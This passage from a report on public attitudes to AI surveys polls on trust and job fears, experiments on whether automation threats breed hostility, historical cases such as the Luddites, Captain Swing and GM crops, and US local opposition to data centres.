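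In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of people in 37 countries, frequent users of AI generally trusted its answers more and felt more positive about it, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was the direction of the relationship. Experience may make people comfortable with AI, or people who already trust it may use it more.

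Opinion of AI in the United States has worsened as use has spread, which suggests that experience alone does not make people comfortable with it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it for such activities fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Using AI may still improve individual opinions while news, politics or the spread of AI at work worsens everyone's.

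The main reason Americans give for not using chatbots is lack of interest. According to The Next Web, Pew found that 51 per cent of US adults did not use them, and that 60 per cent of these non-users (about 31 per cent of all adults) said they were not interested, rather than lacking access or technical ability. Some may lack interest because nobody has shown them what AI can do, which would be a gap in skill rather than access. Others may dislike AI, in which case their hostility is a cause of their not using it rather than a result.

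TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce employment. Much of that gap arises because poorer and less-educated people more often answer "not sure". Suppose 60 per cent of graduates expect fewer jobs and 10 per cent are unsure, while 40 per cent of non-graduates expect fewer jobs and 40 per cent are unsure. Graduates look more pessimistic, but in both groups two-thirds of the people with an opinion expect fewer jobs.

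### Trust and the belief that only a few will gain

Americans have little confidence in businesses or government to handle AI well. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use it responsibly. In the Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it. Asked in the AP-NORC poll which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither could do a good job, while 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

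Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have given both answers, which means they want AI to be developed differently rather than stopped.

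Many people also expect the benefits of AI to be unequal. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that most Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll in May doubted that everyone would benefit, and expected high earners and technology companies to gain while low-paid workers were at risk. The same poll found 51 per cent pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25 per cent optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew's 2026 international survey also found that more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to close it, especially in richer countries.

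These beliefs fit the idea that concentration angers people directly, but the polls don't separate concentration from inequality in general. A person might expect the rich to gain most from AI even if a hundred companies developed it. Pollsters could test the idea by asking people how they would feel about the same AI system if a public laboratory, a small company or a technology giant had built it.

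### Why people in richer countries are more negative

People in poorer countries tend to like AI more, the reverse of what one would expect if poor access caused hostility. The regional figures come from the *AI Monitor 2026*, for which Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI made them excited and whether they made them nervous.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
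|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

North Americans are the least excited about AI and the most nervous. Europeans are less excited than people in Asia but no more nervous. In Asia-Pacific, the shares of people who are excited and who are nervous add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent feel both emotions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also reports this overlap worldwide. Regional averages hide differences between neighbouring countries. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 per cent of Britons are nervous, a much higher share than among other Europeans.

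Two other international surveys, both published in September 2026, asked different questions and got seemingly contradictory results. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pew asked people in a different set of 37 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Across these countries, a median of 37 per cent were mainly concerned and 41 per cent felt both equally. Both results can be right, because a person can have pleasant feelings about a chatbot and still be concerned about what AI will do to society.

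The survey results are more consistent on which countries are most worried. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup found that worry was among the highest in the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. In another international poll, described by GZERO Media (2026), respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views on whether AI would improve society.

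Online polls miss the people with the worst access, but this can't explain all of the greater concern about AI in rich countries. Pew interviews people by phone or in person in most poorer countries and still finds more concern in rich ones. The problem is serious for the Ipsos survey, which interviews people mostly online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Suppose 60 per cent of a country is online and 65 per cent of those people are excited about AI. If only 20 per cent of people offline were excited, the national figure would be 47 per cent (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 20).

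Another reply is that differences between countries can hide the opposite pattern within them. In a hypothetical rich country, 90 per cent of people are online, and 50 per cent of those online and 70 per cent of those offline dislike AI. In a hypothetical poor country, 40 per cent are online, and the shares who dislike AI are 15 and 35 per cent. People without internet access are 20 points more hostile in both countries, yet 52 per cent of people in the rich country dislike AI, compared with 27 per cent in the poor one. Pew's 2025 finding that people who used the internet less were more concerned is some evidence for such a pattern. Poor access might add to hostility, but something else would have to explain why the rich country is more hostile overall.

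Concern about jobs is one possible explanation, because rich countries have more office work that AI can do. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76 per cent of people in South Korea and Australia and 71 per cent in the United States expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with a median of 46 per cent across all 37 countries. In Nigeria, 26 per cent expected fewer jobs and 27 per cent expected more. The differences between countries therefore count against the third link's claim about access but are compatible with its claim about jobs.

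People can expect large job losses from AI and still welcome it, as in South Korea. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), an academic collaboration, asked people in 29 countries about several uses of AI and robots. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that people in South Korea and Japan were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so some answers predate today's AI systems.

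Economic confidence may matter too. In an earlier Ipsos survey, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, excitement about AI seemed to rise with economic optimism. People who have seen living standards rise alongside new technology have reason to expect that to continue. Diego-Rosell suggests that stress unrelated to AI may also affect the answers, which would help explain why Egypt and Palestine, like the United States, were among the countries Gallup found to be negative about AI.

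Nationality is a poor guide to any one person's opinion. Bautista and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variation between countries and W the variation among people in the same country. The ICC was only 5 to 7 per cent, so more than 93 per cent of the variation was among people living in the same country. Even so, national averages can differ a lot. If 60 per cent of people are worried in a typical country and the ICC is 6 per cent, the usual conversion for yes-or-no answers gives about 49 per cent in a country one standard deviation below typical and 70 per cent in a country one above. In the ISSP survey, the share worried that AI would take over many jobs ranged from about 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines.

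The results from the Philippines are also a reason not to generalise about Asia. Respondents there were more worried than those in any other country on all three of the ISSP's questions. But people can worry about something without predicting that it will happen. When Pew asked people in the Philippines what AI would do to the number of jobs, more chose "not sure" than "fewer".

### Whether dislike of AI spreads to other technology

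Bautista and colleagues found that dislike of one use of AI doesn't always extend to others. Americans were more worried about jobs and less comfortable with driverless cars than average, but close to average on robotic surgery.

These questions all concern AI or robots, so they test spread only indirectly. Behaviour offers a little more evidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a third of Americans have a smart speaker, although more adults expect AI to affect society negatively than positively. Many owners don't think of such devices as AI, which weakens the figure as evidence of comfort with AI but also suggests that unease about AI hasn't made people give up familiar gadgets. However, people may keep using technology they distrust.

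Psychological scales can test for spread more directly. The political scientists Zilinsky and Zeitzoff have measured anti-technology attitudes with their own scale, and a 2025 survey of 1,151 adults, published in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, measured "technoparanoia" separately from fear of being replaced at work. Separating the two is useful because a combined score would not distinguish a translator who has lost clients from someone who believes her devices are plotting against her.

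Even a strong correlation between dislike of AI and a general anti-technology score would have two possible explanations. AI may have turned people against technology (the fourth link), or people who never liked technology may also dislike AI. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that each measure statistically accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other (0.5²), whichever came first. To support the fourth link, researchers would need to find that people's anti-technology scores rose after they became hostile to AI, and rose less among similar people who did not become hostile.

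### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 experts, most of whom it found through AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Thirty-nine per cent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public.

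Part of the gap may come from uncertainty among the public. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of the public answers "not sure" to some questions about AI. People who build AI for a living probably have firmer opinions, so a smaller share of positive answers among the public doesn't mean that everyone else is negative.

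The gap between experts and the public does not by itself show that the public is wrong, because experts may not be better informed about everything the survey asked. They know more about how AI systems work and how quickly they are improving. But whether AI will benefit the country also depends on employers, taxes, schools and politics, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about these than an accountant or a union official. Experts have also chosen to work on AI, often for companies that profit from it. People who think the technology does more harm than good are more likely to have left the field or never entered it.

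Experts and the public may also disagree about AI because it affects them differently. If AI raises a researcher's salary and leaves a call-centre worker without a job, both can predict their own futures correctly and still disagree about whether AI is good. Comparing the two groups is more informative on questions with a checkable answer, such as how many jobs an occupation will lose by a given date. If the public repeatedly overestimated the losses and experts did not, that would be evidence of excessive fear. But technical expertise cannot settle how to weigh cheaper services against lost careers.

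## Whether job threats cause hostility

Warnings about job losses make people more worried and sometimes more willing to let governments intervene, but experiments have found little sign that these warnings turn people against AI itself. Votes shifted toward the radical right and Donald Trump in parts of Europe and the United States where industrial robots spread, but these politicians blamed trade and immigration far more than machines. Threshing machines did cause riots in 1830s England, especially where farm workers had few other jobs. Europeans later turned against genetically modified crops for reasons that had little to do with jobs.

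### Experiments that warn people about their jobs

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a warning. Any difference in opinion between readers and non-readers must then come from the warning or from chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the sample grows.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three early experiments on automation and called the resulting paper *No Rage Against the Machines*. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes her finding that greater awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor raised support for policies that would prepare workers. Participants had taken the information in. It changed their factual beliefs about the risk, whether it concerned jobs in general or their own, according to a review of the research by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*

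Zhang measured opinions about policy, so her result is weaker evidence about hostility than her title suggests. Someone could come to hate robots and still think a retraining scheme is pointless.

Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar experiment on AI, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them to expect job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment, but nearer dates generally didn't raise it more than distant ones. Support for limiting automation, the outcome closest to hostility, did not change. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the study could easily have missed differences of up to about six percentage points between two dates.

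A much larger experiment found clearer effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, gave two reasons, and said whether they would sign a Change.org petition. The table shows each statement's effect on the answers, in percentage points relative to the control group.

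| Statement | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted intervention from 64 per cent in the control group to about 71 per cent. The effect was about 11 percentage points in Italy, 6 in the United States and 3 in Germany. The German effect was small enough to be due to chance.

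People can want intervention without being hostile to AI, since they may expect it to be both useful and disruptive. The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses much more often in their written reasons, but it did not detectably increase other arguments against AI. This suggests that worry about jobs did not spread into a general dislike of AI. However, people could give only two reasons, so job losses may have crowded out other complaints.

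The effect had also faded about two months later, when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. They could have missed an effect of two or three points in this smaller sample, but they would probably have detected one as large as the original.

These experiments may underestimate the effect of job fears because most people already have them. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a warning could have changed the prediction of at most the remaining third. If those who already expected job losses had become hostile before the experiment, for example after reading about layoffs, their hostility would already have been in the baseline.

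The pessimistic statement also did not make people more afraid for their own jobs. The experiment therefore tested concern about the country's workers, and people worried about their own pay might react differently.

### More personal threats

In an unpublished 2025 experiment summarised by Battiston and colleagues, Massimo Anelli and three co-authors tried to make the threat personal by showing workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restricting the technology, for example through an automation tax or AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This is better evidence for the third link (that job losses and digital divides make people hostile to AI), because the reaction concerned the technology itself. Supporting a tax on automation is still a fairly mild form of hostility.

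An earlier study in Spain, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), found a similar pattern. People on average saw new workplace technology as positive and had little wish to slow it down. Those who were concerned about it did support slowing it, and the study's experimental results were consistent with this. There was little evidence that concerned people wanted more compensation for workers who lost out.

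Other workers seem to want compensation most. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a research column reprinted by Naked Capitalism, reports experimental evidence that fear of automation increased demand for higher taxes and redistribution. Threatened workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. A union may accept machines and still bargain over how an employer uses them, so these workers could fear for their jobs without being hostile to the technology.

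Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. If policy preferences simply followed from fear for jobs, reducing that fear would have shifted everyone's preferences in the same direction.

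Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of direct experience instead of information. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others to work without it. Seeing ChatGPT do this work did not make people more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology.

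Using ChatGPT also made people like AI more. Those who had used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. But they also supported government-provided training more and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain personally but worried about other people.

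This is strong evidence that contact with a capable AI system does not automatically produce hostility, but much weaker evidence about how workers react when their employers use AI to replace them. The participants controlled the tool, used it for less than half an hour and had all signed up for it before the study. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also far less able to do a whole job than today's agents.

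### Robots and votes

No researcher can lay people off at random to see what they come to hate. Economists have instead studied industrial robots, which replaced real workers in some places much more than in others. Many of these studies use a shift-share measure, which combines the industries a region started with and the number of robots each industry later added:

exposure = s<sub>1</sub> × g<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> × g<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub> × g<sub>n</sub>

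Here s is an industry's share of the region's jobs before the robots arrived, and g is the number of robots per thousand workers that the industry added across the country. Suppose a region has 20 per cent of its jobs in car-making, which added 5 robots per thousand workers, and 80 per cent in other industries, which added 0.5. Its exposure is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.4. A region with only 5 per cent of its jobs in car-making would have an exposure of 0.725. If each extra point of exposure raised a party's vote by 2 percentage points, the first region would give that party 1.35 percentage points more than the second.

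The method is useful because recent local events have little effect on either a region's old mix of industries or the number of robots each industry buys nationwide. A mayor who frightens away investors, for example, changes neither. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, went further and predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries. This helps to exclude national causes, such as a strike wave that both angers voters and persuades companies to automate.

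The main risk is that regions with many car factories differ from others in ways that also affect votes. They may face more foreign competition or have lost more union members. Researchers can control for the differences they have measured, but if old industrial regions would have moved to the right anyway, the method would overstate the effect of robots on votes.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) applied the idea to individuals. Their measure combines the occupations a person would probably have had in the labour market before automation, how easily each occupation can be automated, and how fast the country was adopting robots.

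Suppose a woman would have had a 30 per cent chance of working on an assembly line and a 70 per cent chance of working in a shop. If assembly work scores 0.8 for how easily machines can do it and shop work scores 0.3, her average score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.45. If adoption is 2 robots per thousand workers, her vulnerability is 0.45 × 2, or 0.9. The calculation uses her likely occupation rather than her current one because a machinist who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi would otherwise count as a taxi driver.

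People more exposed to robots showed greater support for the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes such as nativism, cultural traditionalism and a sense of threatened status. Controlling for these attitudes may hide part of the effect, since losing a secure job could make someone more nativist. The 2019 paper found that exposed people also saw their economic conditions as worse, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

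American evidence is similar. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that support for Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in local labour markets more exposed to robots. They calculated that if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

Even a small effect could have changed the result in those states, because Trump won each by less than 0.8 percentage points. Clinton would have won all three if 4 in every 1,000 voters had switched from him to her, so almost any factor with a slight influence on voters could have decided the election.

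More importantly, these studies measure votes, not hostility to technology. Votes also depend on opinions about taxes, immigration, the candidates and other matters, and no major party proposed banning robots. Workers exposed to automation may have wanted to punish the political establishment without having strong feelings about the machines. Anelli and his co-authors present their finding as only one process in an "inherently multi-causal" change, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Stanig suspects that the decline of labour unions helps explain why the reaction benefited the right.

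### Who gets the blame

The political scientist Nicole Wu argues in *Misattributed blame* that grievances against globalisation have economic origins, but that people who lose out often blame the wrong cause and demand policies that do little for them. For example, a worker whose job is at risk from automation may ask for tariffs or less immigration, which would not stop employers from automating.

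Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants in all three of Zhang's studies kept their views on trade and immigration even after reading that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. This suggests that their views did not come only from a mistake about the facts. Some probably disliked immigration for other reasons and would have done so even in a booming economy. Others may have preferred to blame something their government could act on, since it can close a border more easily than it can stop a technology.

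Politicians also influence what people get angry at. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) argue that populist parties directed blame for earlier automation toward trade, offshoring and migration. They expect AI to be easier to politicise directly, because it threatens more people, including well-educated ones, and because parties have seen how much they can gain from economic anger. But other research by Borwein, cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring.

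Workers once blamed imports for job losses caused by automation. They may now make the opposite mistake and blame AI for losses with other causes. Few employers publicly attributed layoffs to robots, but many now attribute them to AI, sometimes when weak sales are a more likely cause. Job losses could then increase hostility to AI even if AI had not caused them.

Borwein and colleagues' survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians suggests that opposition to AI can coexist with older opposition to immigration. They used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The largest group, 37.5 per cent of the sample, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and benefit only companies. These people were more likely than optimists to favour taxing and regulating AI and cutting immigration. The survey can't show that fear of replacement caused either view, and it dates from November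 2023, before most of the layoffs that employers have attributed to AI.

People can also direct their anger at the political system. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes two experiments, one with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and one with 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs reported more erosion of trust in democracy than those who read that it creates them, and they were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. The experiments compared the two messages with each other, so the message about job losses may have lowered trust, the one about job creation may have raised it, or both. The lower willingness to take part looks more like resignation than the start of a revolt against technology.

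Losing a job's meaning may matter as much as losing its pay. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. People who worked mainly for money had the most negative baseline view of AI's political effects. But expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry went with the steepest rise in pessimism about politics among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. This is a correlation, and it could arise because pessimists expect the worst from both AI and politicians. If the pattern is causal, unemployment benefits would address only part of the grievance.

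### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites, whose name now means people who hate technology, were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They were angry mostly about how employers used the machines. The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire had worked on knitting frames for generations. They attacked the frames of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made cheap stockings that gave the trade a bad name, and often left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot".

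In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Skilled workers called croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, destroyed new shearing frames that could do the work with far less labour. Job threats therefore did produce hostility, but toward the particular technology that threatened the jobs. Croppers had no reason to object to machines that didn't threaten their work. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death, so the end of the attacks doesn't show that the workers had accepted the machines.

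The Captain Swing riots are better evidence that job threats cause hostility. About 3,000 riots broke out in the English countryside between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to Caprettini and Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Farm workers burned buildings and drove out the officials who administered poor relief, but most of all they destroyed threshing machines. The machines separated grain from husks, a job that had given many labourers their winter income.

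Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, collected new data on where the machines were and found more riots in those places. But farmers might have bought machines because labourers were already troublesome, in which case unrest would have caused mechanisation. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where the machines would spread. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and unrest could not affect the type of soil a parish had.

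Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of heavy-soil parishes have a threshing machine and 14 per cent have a riot, while 10 per cent of light-soil parishes have a machine and 8 per cent have a riot. If soil affects riots only through the machines, the 20-point difference in machines has caused the 6-point difference in riots. A machine then raises the chance of a riot by 6/20, or 30 percentage points.

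Caprettini and Voth used this method to conclude that threshing machines were an important cause of the unrest. Its weak point is the assumption that soil affected unrest only through the machines. Wheat-growing parishes may have had poorer labourers, or more people out of work in winter, even without the machines.

Their most useful finding for the third link is that the effect varied. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs, and the machines caused more unrest where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already impoverished workers. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire, with machines as the spark and local conditions affecting how far it spread.

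The riots may also have held back new technology. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The summary of the published article omits this result, so the result deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots. If it is right, brief local hostility can have lasting effects even when the authorities suppress it.

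Conditions then differed greatly from today's. English farm labourers could not vote and depended on meagre local relief, but they could easily find and break the threshing machines, which stood in barns. A copywriter who loses clients to a language model can vote and may receive unemployment benefits, but she may never see the data centre where the model runs.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

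European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops shows that a technology can provoke a lasting backlash without threatening many jobs. GM soybeans from the United States began arriving in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Consumers had just learned that official assurances about food could be wrong. Within a few years, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

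Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food mainly feared for their health and for wildlife. They also objected that shops sold GM ingredients without labels, and that a few companies, above all Monsanto, would control the seeds farmers depend on. Some small farmers in France saw a threat to their livelihoods, and destroyed GM crops partly because they feared depending on those companies. But most people who refused to buy GM food had no job at stake.

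Who benefited probably mattered more. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects and earned money for seed companies, but shoppers got food that was neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper, so even a small risk seemed not worth taking. The largest group in Borwein and colleagues' survey similarly expects companies to profit from AI while customers get worse products at higher prices. People could still have this complaint even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed.

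The opposition to GM crops also stayed fairly narrow. Europeans remained much more favourable to medicines made with genetic engineering, such as insulin, and eagerly bought mobile phones in the same years. Later reviews by scientific academies found no evidence that approved GM foods were less safe to eat than other foods. Many people therefore kept a fear that went beyond the evidence of harm without turning against technology in general, so one half of the fourth link can hold without the other.

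### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Hostility to a technology can arise without job loss, as the GM case shows. Job loss also does not always lead to hostility. English parishes where machines arrived but workers could find other employment saw less unrest, and robot exposure did not produce a movement against robots.

Job threats seem to contribute to hostility, but how much depends on circumstances. The English evidence suggests that whether people can find other work matters a great deal. Wu argues that people must also connect their loss with the technology. Both conditions could change quickly with AI. Young people in exposed occupations are already finding it harder to get hired, and employers now link job losses to AI in their own announcements.

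Interviewing the same workers before and after a layoff would better test whether job threats cause hostility, but only if researchers also asked about other technologies and whom else the workers blamed. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a laid-off designer had turned against AI, computers in general, her employer or the government.

There is even less causal evidence about digital divides, the other half of the third link. In many experiments, researchers have warned people about unemployment, but they have rarely given people better access to AI, or better training in it, and then measured hostility. The closest study is by Haslberger and colleagues, who randomly encouraged some people to use ChatGPT and found that using it made their opinions of AI more favorable. People who can't use AI may therefore view it less favorably than they would if they could. But everyone in that study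 already had an account, so it could not measure how people feel when others have a useful tool and they do not.

Researchers could use a lottery for free AI subscriptions and training to help test whether missing out makes people resentful or leaves their opinions unchanged. They would survey the losers and compare their answers with those of similar people in a city without such a programme.

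## Protests, local bans and attacks

Most organised opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026 has targeted data centres, especially in the United States. It has stopped projects worth many billions of dollars and changed how both major US parties campaign. Opponents talk mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and having no say in the projects, and much less about losing their jobs to AI. Attacks on people and property have been rare, and the attackers' motives have varied.

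### How many data centres opponents have stopped

Several organisations track projects affected by local opposition, but they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 such projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

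Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. About half of the $260 billion came in the third quarter. Other counts for that quarter are lower. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae found 16 projects stopped by opposition, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimate of $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the quarter.

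Part of the difference probably comes from judgements about why a developer dropped a project, for example when it faced both angry neighbours and a long wait for electricity. Missing data matter too. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost, so Heatmap thinks its own total is too low.

The cancelled projects amount to about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year, but this ratio overstates the effect of opposition. Developers would have spread the cost of those projects over several years, and they often propose more sites than they intend to build. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 and that only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main American markets was vacant. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still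 Soaring* also reports rapid growth in construction starts. Opposition has made building slower and riskier, but the industry is still growing quickly.

### Town bans and state moratoria

Opponents' main tool is the moratorium, a temporary halt on permits or construction. Some towns have gone further. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one to restrict future data-centre projects. The city already had one, backed by President Trump. The referendum was the first of its kind in the country, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026).

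Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, then permanently banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that a data centre proposed there would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home.

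By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project.

State legislatures have been slower. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) found that by June, 14 had considered a moratorium on data centres. Virginia's bill would cover those of 1 megawatt or more, which includes fairly ordinary server buildings, while bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin start at 100 megawatts. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay.

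New York became the first state with a data centre moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the energy grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism* reports that Texas, under Republican Governor Greg Abbott, also paused new data centres.

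### What the polls can and can't show

Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a local AI data centre. Another poll found a smaller majority, 59 per cent, against one in their community, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, cites polls in which almost 70 per cent of people in both parties oppose data centres, whether or not they live near one. He concludes that this isn't ordinary "not in my back yard" opposition, where people object to a project near them but would accept it elsewhere.

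That conclusion is premature. Even if everyone accepted data centres in remote places and objected only to those near home, a poll that asked about "your area" would find equally high opposition among people who already live near one and people who don't.

A question about a wider ban is a better test of whether people oppose data centres outside their own area. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction. Many of them must therefore be willing to stop data centres they would never see, although some may just want to protect their own town.

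Democrats and Republicans agree more closely about data centres than about the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. If people opposed data centres mainly because of their general opinion of AI, one would expect a similar gap in opposition to data centres.

### The data centre in Saline Township

Saline Township is a small farming community in south-eastern Michigan where the developer Related Digital is building a data centre, known as "The Barn", for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents objected to the loss of farmland, the noise, and the possible effects on wells and electricity bills. In September 2025 the township's elected board refused to rezone the land.

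Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks, letting the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for local purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation. In December the state's Public Service Commission approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that opponents wanted.

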